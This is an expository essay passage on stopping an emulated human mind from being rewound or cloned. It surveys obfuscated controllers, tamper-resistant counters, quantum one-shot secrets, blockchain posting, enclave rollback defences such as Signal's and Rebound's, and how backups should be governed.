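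Researchers proved in 2001 that perfect obfuscation is impossible, as Vitalik Buterin explains in *Obfuscation* (2026). Anyone who has a program's code can learn something they couldn't learn from its answers, for instance by running the program on its own code. Cryptographers now aim for indistinguishability obfuscation, which means that if two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, nobody should be able to tell which of them an obfuscated version came from.

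Obfuscation applies to a calculation that runs once and stops, whereas a mind runs for years. Christiano therefore obfuscates a "controller" that moves the mind forward by one step. To run the treasurer, its host (whoever owns the computer) repeats this cycle:

1. The host gives the controller a file containing the treasurer's encrypted state, along with the next input, such as a second of a visitor's speech.
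2. The controller checks the signature on the file, which proves that the controller produced it.
3. It decrypts the state with its secret key.
4. It calculates the treasurer's next state and anything the treasurer says or does.
5. It encrypts and signs the new state, and returns it to the host with the output.

Because the file is encrypted and signed, the host can't read it, and the controller refuses to run it if the host changes it. But Monday's file still has a valid signature on Tuesday, so the host can give it to the controller with a new input as often as they like, just as Skorobogatov kept restoring the phone's old memory.

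No program on an ordinary computer can prevent rewinding by itself, because the host can restore everything the program might use to record an earlier run. Buterin notes the same limit for digital money, where an obfuscated program can't ensure that a coin is spent only once because it can't prevent anyone from copying it.

### A device that counts

Christiano's first way to guarantee a single timeline uses a small tamper-resistant device that contains a secret signing key and a counter. When the host submits an input, the device signs it together with the counter's current value, then adds one to the counter. The controller accepts an input only if it comes with the device's signature for the correct step.

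Suppose the counter is at 500 when an attacker sends the treasurer a false emergency. The device signs the message with the number 500 and moves to 501. The treasurer refuses, so the attacker restores its state from step 500 and writes a better message. But the controller needs a signature for step 500 on the new message, and the device will never produce one. The attacker can replay the old message with its old signature, but this leads to the same refusal because the treasurer's random noise is part of the saved state.

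The device would also stop an attacker from collecting 20 harmless answers, since the treasurer would remember the earlier questions. And it would limit how many inputs an attacker could try on the home's software. Christiano points out that an attacker could otherwise try trillions, looking for a bug that makes the software leak the mind's code. With modern software engineering, he thinks this search would succeed unless the home were extremely simple.

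A treasurer that wants a second copy of itself can allow one by naming another device to control it. Ideally the manufacturer would sign the public key of every genuine device, so that an attacker couldn't substitute a fake. A trusted company could do the device's job over a network, but every input would then have to travel to the company and back. The device or company wouldn't have to receive whole conversations, and one of Christiano's readers assumed that it would sign only a hash of each input, a short string that identifies it.

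### Devices with two secrets

The second route needs only a simpler device, which Christiano thinks would be somewhat easier to build. It holds two secrets and will reveal either one, but never both. A trusted manufacturer makes many of these devices and gives each a serial number. One secret is the manufacturer's signature on the serial number followed by 0, and the other is its signature on the same number followed by 1.

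At every step, the controller has a list of 100 devices for approving the next input. The host submits the input along with the serial numbers of 100 new devices for the step after that. The controller hashes all of this into 100 bits and shows them to the host. If the first bit is 0, the host must get the 0 secret from the first device, and so on down the list. The controller checks all 100 secrets before it lets the treasurer receive the input.

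A version with four devices shows why this works. Suppose the first false emergency produces the string 0110 and the improved one produces 0011. The second device has already revealed its 1 secret to the attacker, and the fourth its 0 secret. The new message requires the opposite secret from each, which neither will reveal. With 100 devices, the strings for two different messages would differ in about 50 places.

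Christiano notes that an attacker could get around the scheme by finding two inputs with the same string. This is quite feasible with a 100-bit string if the attacker can calculate the strings independently. Among about 2⁵⁰ (roughly a quadrillion) slightly different versions of a message, two will probably match, and a few graphics processors could check that many in days. Since the two versions can name different devices for the next step, a match would split the treasurer into two timelines, each of which the attacker could split again. Using 256 devices and a 256-bit string would raise the work to about 2¹²⁸ hashes, which is far out of reach.

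Each device works only once, though. If the treasurer took in a new input every second, it would use up 8.6 million devices a day at 100 per step, or 22 million at 256 per step.

### A secret that cannot be copied

The third route would remove the need to trust a manufacturer. It uses a small quantum computer, because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state and measuring one generally changes it.

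The controller chooses 100 functions for which two different inputs give the same output. For each function, the quantum computer holds a superposition, a combined state of the two inputs. Measuring the superposition produces one input and destroys the other, and finding both would take an infeasible amount of computing. Each superposition can therefore replace a device with two secrets. The quantum computer can also prove that it still has the superpositions. Before every step, the controller would tell it to change its secrets irreversibly and prove that it had.

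To allow a second copy, the controller would have the quantum computer stretch the 100 secrets to 400, use up 200 of them in checks, and divide the rest between the two minds.

Christiano gave this idea at least an 85 per cent chance of working in principle, though he called it vague and thought it needed new ideas and an expert's analysis. The idea fails if the attacker has a quantum computer large enough to run the whole home in superposition, since the attacker could then rewind the secret together with the mind. In case such computers exist one day, the treasurer could have the quantum computer holding the secret regularly destroy and replace it, so that nobody could later revive the old snapshots.

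A related invention, the one-shot signature, has been developed further. Its signing key is a quantum state, and signing a message requires a measurement that destroys the key. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (Muraleedharan, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reports that cryptographers introduced the idea in 2020 with a flawed security proof, and that others fixed the flaw and gave the first concrete construction in 2025. The 2026 paper works out the quantum circuits in full. A controller could require a one-shot signature that covers both the current input and the public key for the next one, so that the host couldn't sign two different inputs for the same step.

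These signatures aren't secure unless somebody also obfuscates part of the program that makes the keys. Muraleedharan and colleagues left out the obfuscation because it still takes too much computing.

### What the seal costs

All three routes also need an obfuscated controller, and the computing it takes is the biggest obstacle. In 2021 Christiano estimated that the slowdown from obfuscation was closer to a factor of ten billion than a factor of ten. He suggested obfuscating only a small program that checks and decrypts results, and running the brain simulation under homomorphic encryption, which he guessed would eventually slow it down by a factor of 100 to 1,000. The simulation's regular structure might reduce the slowdown further. He wouldn't have been surprised if the whole scheme eventually ran at half normal speed, but he also found slowdowns of 10 or 10,000 times quite plausible.

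Obfuscation is still a very long way from handling a program as large as an emulated mind. Zero Knowledge's *The First Steps Toward Practical iO* reports that obfuscating a four-bit circuit can take more than six hours and produce a 50-gigabyte file. Such a circuit has only 16 possible inputs, so a 16-row table could hold all its answers. PSE's *Machina iO*, the Ethereum Foundation team working on the problem, aims in its 2026 roadmap for inputs of 64 bits or more.

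According to Buterin's *Obfuscation (Part II)* (2026), running the most conservative kind of obfuscated program would take longer than the lifetime of the universe. A newer design, Suegami, Bottazzi and Park's *Diamond iO* (2025), makes one of the slowest stages at least 2¹¹⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁵) times faster. But another stage now takes nearly all the time, and the design relies on new and less tested assumptions. Suegami and colleagues still describe obfuscation as far from practical.

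A third approach repeatedly replaces small pieces of a program with different pieces that do the same thing, until nobody can follow the logic. Buterin (2026), in *Obfuscation (Part III)*, calls this "a wild and risky bet" because its security would rest on years of failed attacks instead of a proof.

*Scalable Private World Computer via Root iO* (Suegami and Bottazzi, 2025) gives a detailed design similar to the plan to obfuscate only a small part, but for private contracts on the Ethereum network. It combines a single obfuscated circuit with homomorphic encryption, short proofs that the encrypted calculations are correct, and a public ledger. Several parties can produce the obfuscated circuit together, and it stays secure if at least one of them is honest. An emulation would probably want its controller to be set up in a similar way, because a single person who set it up could keep the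 secret key.

Homomorphic encryption already works on artificial neural networks of a useful size. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a language model with eight billion parameters on an encrypted text of 128 tokens (words or parts of words) in 366 seconds on one graphics processor. Without encryption, the same chip would need about a hundredth of a second, so encryption makes the calculation tens of thousands of times slower.

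A mind also has to continue from its own last state, which Fan and colleagues' single pass doesn't do. Kanpak and Unat (2026), in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, kept this whole loop encrypted for GPT-2 small, a much smaller language model. Processing the prompt took 4,630 seconds, and each new token then took 544 seconds. Much of the difficulty comes from refreshing the encrypted numbers, which is slow and has to be done repeatedly because every encrypted multiplication leaves less room for further calculation.

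An emulation would be harder to protect than either model. Fan and colleagues encrypt the user's text but leave the model's parameters readable, and the treasurer needs to hide the equivalent, the strengths of its synapses. The researchers also assume that whoever runs the server may try to read the data but will follow the protocol, and the treasurer's host may not follow it. If the treasurer ran at the speed of the Fudan simulation and encryption slowed it by only another 10,000 times, one second of its life would take two weeks.

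The encryption must also last, because a thief who can't open the treasurer's file today can keep it for a century, and by then the mind inside may be the only witness to what it knows. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, Anthropic reported in July 2026 that its AI had broken HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures that had survived two years of expert review. Diamond iO and the encryption that Fan and colleagues use both depend on lattice problems being hard, and Buterin (2026), in *What AI math is like*, lists a quantum attack on lattices among recent discoveries by AI. He adds that most of these discoveries, though not all, would only matter for problems of impractical size.

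### Writing to a public ledger

One of Christiano's readers proposed using a blockchain instead of special devices. A blockchain is a public record that many computers maintain together, adding a new block of entries at intervals. In the versions the reader had in mind, each block takes a lot of computing to produce, so a forger can't easily make a convincing false record.

The treasurer would regularly post to the ledger its name, a hash of its current state and a pointer to its previous post. After each post, it would refuse to continue until many more blocks had been added. If an attacker rewound the treasurer and ran it again with different inputs, its next post would appear alongside one from the discarded run. The treasurer would see that another copy of it had run, and could stop. It could also refuse to run at all without access to the ledger.

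But the treasurer sees only what its host shows it. An attacker can show it the ledger as it stood at the snapshot, without any later posts, but must then forge the blocks that the treasurer is waiting for. Each different run produces a different post, and the forged blocks have to come after that post, so each different run needs a new forgery. The proposal therefore makes repeated attempts harder without preventing them. It also can't detect exact repeats, because identical runs produce identical posts.

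A more serious weakness is the time between posts. If the treasurer posts once an hour, an attacker can save it just after a post and hold any number of 50-minute conversations with it, rewinding before the next post is due, without leaving a trace. To prevent this, the treasurer would have to post each input and wait for new blocks before reacting to it. This might be tolerable before signing a contract, but it would make ordinary conversation impossible. The treasurer could use the ledger only for important decisions, but the attacker could still collect harmless answers.

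The controller could enforce the wait, which would be more reliable than expecting the treasurer to insist on it during a staged emergency. Buterin sees obfuscation and blockchains as complementary because the ledger provides the shared memory that an obfuscated program lacks.

### Attacks that avoid the counter

Another reader pointed out that an attacker could rehearse on a surrogate model trained on what the treasurer says. No device would count these attempts, because the treasurer isn't running. The reader expected future models to capture so much about people in general that a small sample of a person's speech might be enough. Dezfouli and colleagues' programs, which were trained on imitation players before steering real ones, are a modest example of the method.

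The reader suggested that a separate network could rephrase everything the treasurer says to remove traces of its personality, or that the treasurer could talk only to people it trusted not to keep records. Either defence would make it hard for the treasurer to form lasting friendships with outsiders.

A single timeline still makes this attack much harder. The attacker can test a million speeches on the model, but if the first one tried on the treasurer fails, the treasurer will remember it and know what the caller wants. The attacker also can't save the treasurer at a promising moment and return to it, which was the most powerful part of the search.

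A copy of the mind made before the protection began would be far better for rehearsal than any model. Christiano acknowledges that anyone with such a copy could set up the quantum secret separately for each of many duplicates. If the copy is also unencrypted, they don't need the secret. The images from the original brain scan are also a kind of early snapshot, since somebody could rebuild the emulation from them. The treasurer can choose a new passphrase when its protection starts, but it can't so easily change its temperament or replace its oldest friends.

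One reader suggested a chip that loads the mind once and then blows a fuse, so that nobody outside can write to its memory again. The mind could still learn, because its own activity would update the memory. But someone who could read the memory could copy the mind and run it on another machine, so the chip would have to block reading too. The mind then couldn't move to a new chip without some way to tell a safe one from a trap.

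### Counters that companies already use

Cloud companies already protect ordinary programs from rewinding. The programs run in enclaves, areas of a processor whose memory the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read. But they save their data to ordinary disks, and whoever controls a disk can replace today's data with last week's. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual defence. The program hashes all its saved data, combines the hash with the value of a hardware counter that can only go up, and signs the result. When it loads the data again, it rejects anything that doesn't match the counter's current value.

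Crashes make this harder. An attacker who cuts the power at the right moment may leave a half-finished update that matches the counter's next value. A system called Ariadne therefore advances the counter by two after every crash, so that the half-finished update is out of date.

The messaging service Signal uses enclaves to defend against an attack similar to Skorobogatov's. Users who lose their phones can recover their account data with a short PIN, so Signal has to limit guesses, even those made by its own staff or a cloud company's staff. *Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System*, by Connell, Fang and colleagues, describes the design. It keeps the count of guesses in the enclaves' memory, with copies on several machines, instead of on a disk that someone could restore to an earlier state. It also divides each user's secret among three clouds, each with a different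 make of enclave, so an attacker who breaks two of them still gets only the permitted number of guesses. The servers cost a quarter of a cent per user per year.

Connell and colleagues divided the secret because attackers have repeatedly extracted data from secure hardware. Requiring three companies to sign a counter for every input could protect an emulation in a similar way. A counter is tiny, so this would add little overhead apart from the delay.

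Running the entire mind in an enclave would avoid the enormous slowdown from obfuscation, and it seems the most realistic option for an early emulation. But its security would depend entirely on one make of hardware. An attacker who broke into the enclave once could copy the mind's code and run it without consulting any counter. Dividing the mind itself among three companies is possible in principle. Fan and colleagues describe methods that let several parties compute jointly on data none of them can see, but these need constant, high-volume communication, and some fail if the parties collude.

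### Backups and captors

A mind that nobody can rewind is also hard to restore from a backup. One reader worked out that, under the scheme with the counting device, if the treasurer's current state is lost, a year-old backup can run only on the inputs the treasurer received during that year, in the same order and with their original signatures. Someone who has kept the full record of those inputs can bring the backup up to date, but at normal speed this takes a year, which the treasurer lives through again. If the computer's owner was hostile, they probably won't hand over the record, in which case the backup is useless.

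A captor can still delete a treasurer that refuses to run without a valid counter. The reader worried that an emulation which refuses to cooperate gives its captor no reason to keep it. Another commenter replied that this was intended, since an attacker who expects to gain nothing won't start, and that deletion might be better than endless coercion. That seems right for someone facing torture, but it is less reassuring for a treasurer whose host has only gone bankrupt.

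The reader also considered letting trusted people certify that the original was lost, so that a backup could start without the missing inputs. The restored mind would lose everything since the backup, and the reader asked whether anyone would be happy to go back to who they were ten years ago. Many people probably would be if the alternative were death.

Burke and colleagues built Rebound, a system for companies with a similar conflict. A company that releases faulty software wants to return to the previous version quickly, but ordinary protection treats every return to an old version as an attack. Rebound treats an authorised restore as a new step forward. If version 12 is faulty and the company restores version 7, the old contents become version 13, with a note of where they came from. A permanent log records who ordered the restore and why, and the hardware counter protects the log along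 with the data. The company can also put a "tombstone" on a version to prevent anyone from restoring it again. This added less than a second to simple software builds.

With this system, the treasurer could mark a snapshot from a lonely week with a tombstone, and after any restore it could read how many restores had come before. The controller would have to deliver the log directly, because a host who passed it on could leave out the latest entries. The system could also enforce rules about restores. Suppose it allowed one a month, and each attempt on the treasurer had a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. An attacker who used every permitted restore would have about a 1.2 per cent chance of succeeding within a year, and would need 83 years to reach 63 per cent.

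Deciding who may authorise a restore is a harder problem, which Burke and colleagues leave to the people who run the system. Rebound can't stop an authorised insider from ordering a harmful restore, though it can stop them from hiding it. A reliable record may be enough for ordinary software, because the company can undo the damage. But an emulated treasurer may already have given up the passphrase by the time it finds the rewind in the log.

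Requiring the treasurer's consent isn't enough either. An attacker might talk it into agreeing, and a treasurer whose mind had been damaged might be unable to agree when it most needed a restore. The treasurer could leave instructions in advance and require a trustee to approve each restore as well. But the treasurer who wrote those instructions isn't quite the one who would lose the last month in a restore. The later one may, for example, have fallen in love since the instructions were written.

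If trustees start a backup of a kidnapped treasurer while the captor keeps the original and its counting device disconnected from the network, there are two treasurers, and the captor can still run one of them. The controller could prevent this by requiring a fresh permit from the trustees every day. A stolen treasurer would then stop within a day of losing contact, after which the trustees could safely start the backup. But a long network failure would stop every emulation that relied on the same trustees, whether or not it had been stolen, and anyone who gained control of the trustees could stop them all on purpose.
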